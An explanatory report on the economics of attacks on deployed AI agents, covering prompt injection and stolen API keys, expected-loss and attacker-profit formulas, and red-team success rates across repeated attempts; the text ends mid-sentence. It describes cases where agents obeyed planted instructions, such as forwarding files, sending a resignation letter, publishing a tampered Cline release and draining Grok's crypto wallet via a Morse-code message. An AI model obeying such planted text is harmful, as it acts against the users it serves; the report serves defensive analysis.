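# The economics of attacks on deployed AI systems: blocking attacks and limiting their damage

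## Repeatable attacks on AI systems and the two ways to defend

The economics of attacks on deployed AI systems concerns what attackers spend and gain when they abuse AI models that companies and individuals use, and what defenders get for the money they spend in response. This report covers two kinds of attack. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against the wishes of the person it serves. In the abuse of stolen API keys, an attacker obtains the secret string that lets a program use a paid service, and the service bills the string's owner for the attacker's usage. Most attempts at either attack fail, but each costs little and the attacker can try again, so an attack that fails 999 times in 1,000 may still be worth making.

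Defenders can lower the chance that an attempt works or limit the harm a successful attempt does. With many older software flaws, defenders rarely face this choice because a programmer can fix the flaw permanently. Nobody has yet found such a fix for prompt injection.

### From a planted email to a harmful action

A language model on its own turns text into more text. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by reading email, running code or making payments. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other government agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists an agent's usual parts: the model, tools, outside data sources, memory and a planning procedure. The agent also has permissions, which determine what it can do.

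OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on an assistant that can read its owner's inbox and send mail from her account. The attacker sends the owner an email containing instructions for the assistant to forward her tax documents to an outside address. Nothing happens until the owner asks the assistant to summarise her unread mail. The software around the model then adds the text of her messages to the model's context window, which is the text the model uses to produce its next output. The context window now contains both the owner's request and the attacker's instructions.

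If the model ignores the planted sentences, the owner gets her summary and the attacker has wasted one email. If the model follows them, it produces tool calls, which are short pieces of structured text that each name a tool and its inputs. One call searches for the tax documents and another sends them to the attacker's address. The surrounding software carries out both calls with the owner's login, so on the mail server the theft looks like a customer sending an attachment.

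The tax documents are hypothetical, but OpenAI also demonstrated a working attack of the same kind on the agent in Atlas, its web browser. A model that OpenAI had trained to search for such weaknesses placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

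Other products have had the same problem. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, a flaw through which one email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out files. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email was written as a dull note about restructuring materials, but one passage told the reader's assistant that it had full authority to submit an employee's details to an outside system. The attack worked in half of the tests with one particular user request. Criminals have also adopted the technique. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both AI assistants and their human users, though this doesn't show that any of the emails succeeded.

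### Why the weakness persists

A model receives its input as tokens, which are words or parts of words represented as numbers. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a stranger's email reach the model as one sequence of tokens. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with traditional computing systems, which strictly separate executable code from user data. A language model has no such separation, so a command inside a document can carry the same authority as a command from the developer.

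Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each passage in tags that give its source and training models to obey some sources and treat others only as information. The tags help, but they are only more tokens, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes them as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers a reason. In its experiments, models inferred who was speaking from the style of a passage, even where the tag identified someone else.

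On 8 December 2025, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. SQL is a language that programs use to give commands to databases. Some websites build an SQL command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a surname. In SQL injection, an attacker types SQL instead of a surname, and the database runs it. Prompt injection is similar in that the attacker supplies data and the system executes it as an instruction.

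Programmers stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as a value for the blank. The database engine treats commands and values differently, so it cannot interpret anything the visitor types as a command. David C argues that this fix doesn't work for language models because they make no such distinction internally: "there is only ever 'next token'". His example is a recruiting system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, and to the model that line is as much an instruction as the recruiter's own request.

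David C therefore prefers to describe the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. Developers can still reduce the likelihood or impact of an attack, but a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also expects prompt injection to cause a wave of break-ins like the one SQL injection caused. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and a decade of break-ins passed before safer defaults made it rare.

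Sources differ on whether prompt injection can ever be fully prevented. David C hedges the claim that it can't be ("may never", "a good chance"), and OpenAI thinks it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem and doesn't say whether it can be solved. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove mathematically that perfect prevention is impossible in any model that maps instructions and data into the same space of numbers without some enforced separation. Even if the proof holds, it covers only current architectures and rules out only perfect prevention. A defender's budget depends almost entirely on how often attacks succeed, and the proof is compatible with a success rate of one in ten or one in a million.

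Repeating an attack is worthwhile only if each attempt has some chance of success. An attacker who tries SQL injection a million times against a site with parameterised queries gains nothing, but one who plants a million emails may gain a good deal, even if each has only a tiny chance of working.

### Stolen API keys

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another's service. A company that offers an email assistant can have its software send text to a model provider's API and pay by volume, instead of running the language model itself. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that gives the program access to the paid service. The provider bills the key's owner for the usage, and it checks only the key, so it cannot see who is using it.

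A stolen key is worth money because it gives the thief, or anyone else who uses it, computing they would otherwise have to buy. Agents also use secret keys to log in to other services and to one another. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that thieves can steal these keys when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. Someone who holds an agent's key can pass for the agent, and the logs will record what they do as the normal activity of a trusted system.

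Both attacks can affect the same victim. An agent often stores the keys to the services it uses, so if planted text in an email gets the agent to reveal them, the attacker can keep exploiting them after the owner has deleted the email.

### Attempts, success rate and damage

Ordinary injections usually failed in tests by Ye and colleagues on an agent that had to summarise a web page. They succeeded in 0 to 2 percent of attempts on every model but one, where they succeeded in 26 percent. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 account by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives a success rate of roughly 0.1 percent for a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 on one benchmark. The rate rises to 5 or 6 percent when the attacker can make 100 attempts and adapt them along the way. These rates are for particular attacks on particular systems, and a well-made attack on an unprepared target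 can succeed far more often, as the restructuring email did when it worked half the time.

Key thieves can also repeat their attempts easily. A program can test whether a string is a live key with one request, and if a revoked key returns an error, it can try the next candidate at once. Repetition does carry some risk for the attacker. David C expects that attackers will have to refine an attack before it works, and advises defenders to watch for failed tool calls and API calls, which may reveal the early stages.

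The standard way to put a price on a threat of this sort is the expected loss:

**expected loss = number of attempts × chance of success per attempt × average damage per success**

Suppose that 10,000 emails with planted instructions reach a company's assistants in a year, that one in 1,000 succeeds, and that a success costs the company $2,000 on average. The company should expect ten successes and a loss of $20,000. (Whether the attacker makes a profit is a separate sum, which sets his takings against his own costs.)

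Under the formula, prevention covers measures that lower the chance of success per attempt, such as filters that screen incoming text and training that teaches a model to ignore planted instructions. Containment covers measures that limit the damage after an attempt has succeeded, such as narrow permissions, spending caps and sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can reach. Some measures seem to fit both definitions. If a rule outside the model stops the tax documents from leaving the company, the attack could be said to have failed, or to have succeeded without doing damage. Measuring the success rate with such outside limits switched off, and counting their effect only as a reduction in damage, avoids counting the same benefit twice.

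The blast radius of an agent or a key is the most damage an attacker could do with it. Average damage cannot exceed the blast radius and may be well below it, since many attackers will not find or want everything within reach. An assistant that can read only one folder and cannot send anything has a small blast radius, however easily attackers can manipulate its model.

The company in the example can either add a filter that halves the success rate or change permissions to bring the average damage down to $500. These figures are invented, but real ones combine in the same way.

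| Defence | Successes per year | Damage per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Filter only | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Narrower permissions only | 10 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Both | 5 | $500 | $2,500 |

Few organisations have to choose between blocking attacks and limiting their damage. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* lists model training and automated monitoring alongside sandboxing and asking the user to confirm consequential actions, and the government agencies also recommend several overlapping layers. Containment can also fail, which is one reason to keep the layers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, the security researcher Ariel Fogel told a 2026 conference that lists of pre-approved commands had made some injections easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already on the list.

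Where an organisation should spend its next dollar therefore depends on the defences it already has. In the table, the filter saves $10,000 a year for a company with no other defence, but only $2,500 for one that has already narrowed its permissions. If the filter costs $4,000 a year, it is worth buying only for the first company. The risks also change over time. Anthropic reports that training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood of failure in its own products, but that the potential damage has grown because its staff now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access the company would have rejected outright a year earlier.

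## What an attacker spends and earns

How often attackers target a company depends partly on whether the attacks are profitable. For an attacker who wants money, profit depends on four quantities. Developing the attack has a fixed cost F, which covers finding a vulnerable product, writing an injection that works on it and arranging a way to collect the proceeds. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and each success returns R.

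### When an attack pays

An attacker who makes n attempts can expect np successes, worth npR in total. The attempts cost nc and the development costs F, so:

**expected profit = n(pR − c) − F**

If pR is less than c, every attempt loses money on average, and making more of them only adds to the loss. If pR is greater than c, the attacker recovers F after F/(pR − c) attempts and makes a profit from then on. Leaving F aside, he breaks even when pR equals c, so:

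**break-even success rate = c/R**

Suppose an attack costs $2,000 to develop and $0.0001 per attempt, and one attempt in 100,000 succeeds and brings in $50. Excluding development, the break-even success rate is one in 500,000, so the attacker succeeds five times as often as he needs to. Each attempt earns an average of $0.0004 after its cost, so he recovers the $2,000 after five million attempts. After ten million, all but 100 attempts have failed, but those 100 have brought in $5,000. Subtracting $1,000 for the attempts and $2,000 for development leaves a profit of $2,000.

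The formula treats p and R as constants, so the attacker does best by trying as often as possible. In practice a large campaign gets noticed, and the vendor changes the product or rival criminals copy the method. If the attack stops working after N attempts, the attacker profits only if pR − c exceeds F/N. If a vendor stopped the attack in the example after four million attempts, the attacker would lose $400 overall, even though each attempt was worth making.

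An injection planted on a web page costs the attacker the same whether ten agents read it or ten million, whereas in an email campaign he pays for each message. For web pages, c is therefore close to zero and nearly all the expense is in F. However, the attacker doesn't control n, because he has to wait for agents to visit the page.

### Why the attacker's return differs from the victim's loss

The return R differs from the average damage in the formula for expected loss. In OpenAI's demonstration, the agent sent a resignation letter that could have lost its user a job but would have earned the attacker nothing. An injection that deletes every file on a computer also harms the owner without earning a thief any money.

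Even when an attacker steals something valuable, he may struggle to turn it into money. Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2016) gives the example of bank passwords in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit money mules, people who receive the stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method such as Western Union. Each mule can make only one or two transfers before payments start to bounce. The supply of mules therefore limits how much thieves can cash out, however many passwords they have, and Herley thinks this explains reports that stolen logins sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar. He also cites a market where hijacked computers in developed countries sold for $100 to $180 per thousand, or less than 20 cents each, although the owner of one may spend a day cleaning it up.

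An attacker can also gain more than the victims lose. If a shop plants text that makes shopping assistants recommend its products, each misled customer may lose very little while the shop gains a sale.

Damage determines how much a successful attack costs the defender, while R influences how many attempts attackers make. Holding outgoing payments for a day, so that the bank can still cancel them, lowers R and may deter thieves, even though the model is no harder to fool. This reasoning applies only to attackers who want money. A vandal, a business rival or a foreign intelligence service may attack even if the attack earns them nothing.

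### Spam as a measured precedent

Criminals rarely disclose their finances, so p and R are usually guesses. Email spam is an exception because of an experiment reported in *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008). In the paper, as in the condition above, a campaign is profitable only if the conversion rate (the share of emails that lead to a sale) times the profit per sale exceeds the cost of delivering a message. The cost and the profit per sale were fairly easy to estimate from market prices. The conversion rate was harder to estimate because it depended on how hundreds of millions of people reacted to spam, and the researchers knew of no well-documented measurement.

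They obtained one by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers that a criminal controls remotely). Storm's master servers relayed orders through intermediate machines, called proxies, to the worker machines that sent the spam. The researchers ran eight of these proxies and changed the orders passing through them, so that links in emails Storm would have sent anyway led to copies of the spammers' websites on the researchers' own servers. The copied sites could not infect visitors' computers or collect card details, so a "sale" in the study means a visitor reached the purchase page.

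According to lecture slides on *Spamalytics*, the experiment ran from 21 March to 15 April 2008, and Storm sent 347,590,389 emails advertising an online pharmacy. Those emails produced 28 sales, or one for every 12.4 million sent. The orders would have brought in $2,731.88, an average of just under $100 each. Storm also sent about 122 million emails meant to infect new computers, and 541 machines ran the harmless program that the researchers had substituted for the real one. This was about one machine for every 226,000 emails, so getting people to run a program was much easier than selling them pills.

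Sales look too low to support a business. Commercial spammers charged a little under $80 per million emails, so sending the pharmacy campaign at that price would have cost more than $25,000. The spammer also kept only a commission, probably about half the revenue. With R at about $49 and c at $0.00008, the break-even success rate is roughly one in 610,000, and the measured rate was a twentieth of that.

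Kanich and colleagues nevertheless inferred that the campaign made money, since Storm kept sending it. They suggest that the botnet's operators were also selling the drugs and therefore didn't pay the market price for delivery. Their main expense would have been writing and maintaining the software, which the researchers guess cost about as much as two or three good programmers. In the formula, they had moved their costs from c to F. The experiment covered roughly 1.5 percent of Storm, and scaling up gives annual sales of about $3.5 million. The operators would have kept perhaps $1.75 million of that, enough to pay a few programmers.

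The researchers warn strongly against applying their conversion rates to anything else, and 28 sales is a small sample. The rates can't be applied to prompt injection, where the attacker has to fool a model rather than a person. But the study does show that a criminal business can survive on a success rate of less than one in ten million if each attempt costs almost nothing, and it suggests that such a business may have thin margins. The researchers found this somewhat encouraging, because a spammer who barely makes money is vulnerable to any new defence that cuts his sales or raises his costs.

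### Attacks at scale and attacks on chosen targets

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, from targeted attacks, which require effort for each person. Spam is scalable because doubling the number of recipients adds very little to the cost. Researching a finance director and writing her a convincing email is a targeted attack, and attacking a second director takes about as much work as the first.

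Scalable attacks reach orders of magnitude more people than targeted ones, so a targeted attacker has to earn more from each victim. Herley argues that this is possible only when a few people hold most of the value and outsiders can see who they are. Wealth meets the first condition, since fewer than 2 percent of Americans have more than the average. Attacking anyone else isn't worth a targeted attacker's time, which helps explain why so many people with poor security come to no harm.

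An attacker also has to spend resources finding the right victims. In his later paper, Herley considers an attacker who needs one attack in 20 to succeed, in a population where only one person in 10,000 is worth attacking. The attacker must find a visible feature that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. With a weaker signal, attacking the unprofitable targets costs more than the profitable ones bring in.

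Invented figures show how much these costs matter:

| Attack | Cost per attempt (c) | Return per success (R) | Break-even success rate (c/R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass email | $0.0001 | $50 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Hand-written attack on an ordinary user | $100 | $50 | Cannot break even |
| Hand-written attack on a rich target | $100 | $100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| AI-written attack on an ordinary user | $1 | $50 | 1 in 50 |

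Prompt injections can be scalable or targeted. Text on a public web page, or in an email sent to a million inboxes, is scalable. It may have one advantage over spam, because copies of the same model are more alike than people are, so an injection that works on one assistant has a good chance of working on others that use the same model. A targeted injection is written for a specific company's agent, with its own tools and permissions.

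The last row of the table shows how AI could weaken Herley's distinction. If a model can research a victim and write the injection for a dollar, an attacker can afford to tailor attacks to people who would not have been worth an afternoon of a criminal's time. The attacker would still have to find out which of them have an agent worth hijacking, which is hard because an outsider usually cannot tell what someone's email assistant can do.

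### What injections on the public web are for

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections already planted on the web. It searched Common Crawl, an archive of monthly web snapshots, each with two to three billion pages. A first pass picked out pages containing phrases typical of injections. Many of the matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection, so Google then used its Gemini model to check whether the suspicious text was part of the page's subject, and people reviewed the results.

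Many of the injections that remained were pranks, such as hidden text telling AI assistants to change their tone. Some site owners wanted assistants to add useful context when summarizing a page, and others wanted them to recommend the owner's business. Some tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never stops loading. A small number of injections tried to steal data, and others tried to delete the files on a user's machine. Google classed these two kinds as malicious. It thought the deletion attempt it examined was unlikely to work, and its example of attempted data theft was a site owner's experiment. It did not find significant numbers of advanced attacks, including the data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

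Google repeated the search on several versions of the archive and found that detections in the malicious category rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate the number would triple in a year, but the percentage comes without the underlying counts, and a three-month rise from a small base may not last. The security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of injections on live websites in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

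A larger academic study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two further sources that scan internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387. Most of the injections were copies, with 54 templates accounting for 95 percent of them, as one would expect of a scalable attack with a small F. Site owners had written about four in five of the injections in the Common Crawl sample.

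Few of these injections could have made anyone money. The largest group, 8,469 of the 15,387, tried to make the model produce garbage. Thousands more were meant to protect personal information or copyright, or to reveal that a visitor was a bot. Only 13 tried to extract data, and nine of those asked only for the model's own hidden instructions. More had a milder commercial purpose, with 1,040 promoting some product or content and 48 promoting job candidates to the AI systems that screen applications. When the researchers tested injections on 13 models, the models complied in at most 8 percent of trials, and in about 1 percent or fewer when they received the page with its structure intact.

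Both studies probably miss the most capable attackers, because they relied on searches for known phrases, which a serious thief has every reason to avoid. Google's search also left out most social media, and neither study had access to private email. The counts are therefore better evidence about cheap, scalable injections than about targeted ones.

### A hijacked coding tool and a drained wallet

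Cline is an AI tool for programmers. In December 2025 its developers set up an agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the issues people post on GitHub, where the developers keep Cline's code. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, any GitHub user could open an issue, and the agent could run commands on the machine it ran on. Someone put an injection in an issue's title. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes how the attacker hijacked the agent and then tampered with stored files that Cline's other automated jobs used, which gave the attacker credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

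On 17 February 2026 the attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the computer of anyone who downloaded it. Cline withdrew the release after about eight hours and roughly 4,000 downloads, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

The attack may have cost very little to develop. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness to Cline, received no response and published his findings on 9 February. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) raises the possibility that someone read his account and used it before Cline fixed the problem. If so, Khan had already done most of the work that F normally covers.

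There is no record of the attacker making money from the attack. Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious, and the rest of the release was identical to the previous version. At the prices Herley cites for hijacked computers, 4,000 machines would have sold for between $400 and $720. Programmers' machines are probably worth more, because they often hold passwords and API keys that a thief could use or resell. The potential damage was much larger than either sum, because the attacker could have sent those 4,000 users any program.

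The Cline attack combined both of Herley's categories. The attacker targeted the injection at one project, whose update system then delivered the result to thousands of people at no extra cost per victim.

A theft in May 2026 does have a dollar figure. Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by posting on the social network X, where its automated account is called Bankrbot. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and had created one for Grok, xAI's chatbot. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* explains that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, so Grok's public posts could authorise a payment.

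The attacker first sent the wallet a digital membership token, which appears to have expanded what it could transfer. He then asked Grok to translate a Morse code message containing a payment instruction and pass it on to Bankrbot. When Grok posted the translation, Bankrbot carried out the instruction and sent the attacker three billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB, which OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values at $150,000 to $200,000. The case is slightly unusual for a prompt injection because the attacker wrote to Grok directly instead of hiding text in something another user had asked it to read. For Bankrbot, though, it was a standard prompt injection, since the attacker's instruction reached it through a source it trusted.

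The attacker probably kept much less than the headline figure. He sold the tokens soon after the theft, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* reports that linked funds were later "returned or converted". BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankr put the returned share at about 80 percent and that the rest was in dispute. If he kept all of the remainder, he made $30,000 to $40,000. According to TodayOnChain, a group representing holders of the currency claimed that he offered to return the money only after community members obtained his personal details. An attacker who is identified can lose the profit from a successful theft.

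In both incidents an outsider could judge the target's value in advance, as one would expect from Herley's argument. Anyone can look up a wallet's balance on a public blockchain, or read the automation files in a public GitHub project to see whether an agent there can run commands.

### Why the known losses are small

This kind of attack costs very little to try, yet the record contains only a handful of incidents and one theft of less than $200,000. Research on defences has made important progress, but that doesn't explain the small losses well. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model that reduced an attacker's success rate on a standard test to 8.8 percent with 800 attempts at each task, compared with 78.8 percent for the best earlier defence of the same type. But an attacker whose attempts cost a hundredth of a cent each can make money at success rates thousands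 of times lower. If defences were the main obstacle, the two web studies should also have found many serious but failed attempts at theft, and they found very few. The agents in the Cline and Bankr cases had weak protection, and the attacks on them succeeded.

It seems more likely that there have been few agents worth attacking. Google notes that AI systems often could not carry out malicious actions reliably even after an attacker had taken control of them, which lowers both p and R. Chen and colleagues add that fear of prompt injection has held back the use of agents. If only one inbox in 10,000 has an assistant that can move money or send files, an attacker wastes most of a mass mailing and has no easy way to choose better targets. This explanation will weaken as companies give agents more access. Google expects the attacks to grow in scale and sophistication for that reason, and because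 criminals are using AI to make their operations cheaper.

The record is also consistent with access being hard to turn into money. Whoever hijacked Cline could run programs on thousands of computers but has no known earnings from it. The one theft with a dollar figure involved cryptocurrency, which a thief can sell within minutes and no bank can take back, yet most of the money was apparently returned. Attackers have made so few serious attempts because valuable targets are scarce and access is hard to turn into money, not because defences are strong.

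Under-reporting is harder to test. Both incidents left public traces, one in a software registry and the other on a blockchain. An assistant that forwards confidential documents to a stranger leaves only a record of a normal email from its owner's account, and the company may never notice or prefer not to tell anyone. Cryptocurrency thefts may therefore dominate the record partly because they are public. Income from injections that promote products is just as hard to observe, since a shopper who follows a manipulated recommendation has no reason to report a crime.

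Some losses have almost certainly gone unreported, but that is weak evidence of a large hidden trade. Herley points out that widely quoted estimates of cybercrime losses have been wrong by orders of magnitude. Before the Storm experiment, the press quoted an IBM expert who claimed that the botnet's spam earned "millions and millions of dollars every day". Kanich and colleagues estimated that its pharmacy campaign brought in about $7,000 a day.

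## How repeated attempts raise the chance of success

An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts is a small risk if the attacker gets one attempt, but it is almost certain to work at least once if the attacker gets 10,000. A published success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. How quickly the chance of success grows with repetition depends on how much the targets differ.

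### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the attempts before it. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)², and k in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case the attacker has succeeded at least once, so:

**chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

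When the result is small, it is close to k times p. For example, ten attempts that each have a one in 1,000 chance of success give a combined chance of almost exactly one in 100. The attacker reaches an even chance after about 0.7/p attempts and a 99 percent chance after about 4.6/p, which is roughly 700 and 4,600 attempts for an attack that works once in 1,000. At $0.0001 each, the price assumed earlier for mass email, 4,600 attempts cost 46 cents.

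The expected-loss formula instead uses the average number of successes, which is k times p whether or not the attempts affect one another. It counts each success as a new loss, which suits a provider with a million customers, but an attacker who breaks into the same mailbox ten times may steal the same documents each time. A company with one valuable agent should care more about the chance that the attacker gets in at least once.

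### Some targets fall easily and others hold

*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an article in The Decoder, gives November 2025 figures from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them. A single strong attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with 100. The formula gives much higher rates.

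| Attempts | Formula with p = 4.7% | Measured | Model with two kinds of scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

The formula fails here because 4.7 percent is an average over scenarios with different success rates. Each scenario is a test situation with its own task, tools and attacker's goal. Suppose attacks never succeed in one scenario and succeed on 20 percent of attempts in another. The average is 10 percent, so the formula gives a 65 percent chance of success within ten attempts. But the chance is still zero in the first scenario and is 89 percent in the second, so the true average is 45 percent. The formula overestimates the average whenever success rates differ between scenarios and k is greater than one, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k rises more slowly as p grows.

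The last column of the table applies the same idea to Opus 4.5. It assumes that attacks succeed on about 7.5 percent of attempts in 63 percent of the scenarios and never succeed in the other 37 percent. This crude model matches the measurements almost exactly. In the model, an attacker's first attempt has a 4.7 percent chance of success. Many of the vulnerable scenarios are broken within ten attempts, so in the scenarios that remain unbroken, the chance drops to about 3.3 percent on the eleventh attempt and about 0.3 percent on the 51st.

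Three data points can't establish that the model is right, because other mixtures would fit them too. The 37 percent aren't necessarily immune, since a scenario in which an attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would look immune in a test of 100. An attacker who learns from his failures can also do better on his 50th attempt than on his first, which raises the results towards the formula's prediction or above it.

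### What the system cards report

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document published in February 2026 that describes the model's tests and risks, gave results for up to 200 attempts. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface by clicking and typing, 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt the success rate had reached 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with Anthropic's additional safeguards. Applying the formula to the single-attempt rate would give more than 99 percent after 24 attempts. The 200-attempt rates correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later tests of this kind, so even without the additional safeguards, all 200 attempts probably failed in three scenarios. In a coding environment, 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 produced no successes.

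In Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.7, the success rate rose from roughly 0.1 percent on one attempt to 5 or 6 percent after 100 adaptive attempts. That is below the 9.5 percent the formula gives for equal, independent attempts, even though the attacker could revise the attacks along the way.

The card for Claude Opus 5 reports two kinds of test. The first uses a fixed set of attacks. According to TechFeed, the set contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, and Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The attacks came from a red-teaming competition, in which outsiders try to break a system so its makers can learn from it. The competition was probably the public one that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe.

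| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Formula for 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The most robust model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, against which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5 percent of the time. Anthropic points out that an attacker had a better chance with one attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol than with 15 on Opus 5. These are Anthropic's own figures about its competitors. Dziemian and colleagues include staff of OpenAI and Meta, which makes it less likely that the contest favoured Anthropic. But VentureBeat found that neither OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 nor Google's for Gemini 3 gave success rates by number of attempts, so outsiders have little to check Anthropic's comparison against.

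Anthropic warns that a fixed set of attacks can create a false sense of security, because a model may resist every known attack and still fail against a new one. Its second kind of test therefore uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines its attacks based on models' responses. Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario. The results below are for models that reasoned before acting and had no additional safeguards.

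| Model and setting | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts | Formula for 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, graphical interface | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The last row is the clearest case of attempts that are not independent. Shade made 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 on graphical interfaces, and about 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario. Roughly one attempt in 13 succeeded in that scenario, while all 2,600 attempts in the other thirteen failed. The average success rate of 0.54 percent therefore greatly understates the risk for a company whose agent resembles the weak scenario.

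The coding results show why defenders need both columns. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the success rate per attempt fell by a factor of nearly 13, but the number of scenarios that Shade could break within 200 attempts fell by less than half. The chance of success therefore fell much more for an attacker with one attempt than for a persistent one.

Some of the improvement in coding may come from the test itself, because Shade refined its coding attacks on earlier models before trying them on the latest ones. On graphical interfaces it optimised directly against the test cases, and the success rate per attempt fell just as much, so most of the improvement is probably real. Anthropic calls both tests deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and each extra attempt raises the chance that somebody notices.

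The tests are also too small to rule out the very low success rates at which cheap attacks can still be profitable, although a test of this size with no successes does rule out high ones. The mass mailing in the previous section broke even at one success in 500,000 attempts. If an attack works once in 10,000 attempts, 2,600 attempts will produce no successes more than three-quarters of the time.

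### Why the scores do not form a trend

In order of release, the success rates for a single attempt are 4.7 percent for Opus 4.5, 17.8 percent for Opus 4.6, 0.1 percent for Opus 4.7, 0.5 percent for Opus 4.8 and 0.2 percent for Opus 5. These rates come from different attacks on different tasks, so they don't show that Opus 4.6 was nearly four times as easy to attack as Opus 4.5. The coding results have the same problem. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in its test, while Opus 4.8 failed on 7 percent of attempts in a later one. A stronger attacker or harder scenarios would explain that difference better than a sudden decline in the model's resistance.

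The measured success rate of attacks depends more on the test than on most differences between models. Without additional safeguards, a single attempt on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5 percent of the time with the fixed set of attacks, 7 percent with Shade in coding and 31.5 percent when professional attackers targeted it in a browser. TechFeed reports that the fixed set replaced an older Gray Swan benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, because Claude models had come close to the best possible score on it. When developers switch to a harder test once their models pass the old one, the reported success rate of attacks can rise even as the models improve.

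Comparisons between models also depend on where the attacks came from. Anthropic excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison on the fixed set because contestants wrote those attacks to target that model. The safest comparisons are between models that faced the same attacker in the same scenarios with the same number of attempts, as in each table above.

### What a success costs the attacker

To compare these rates with what an attacker earns, they have to become a price. Suppose he attacks 100 targets, spends $3 on each on average and breaks 20 of them. He has spent $300 on 20 successes, or $15 each. In general:

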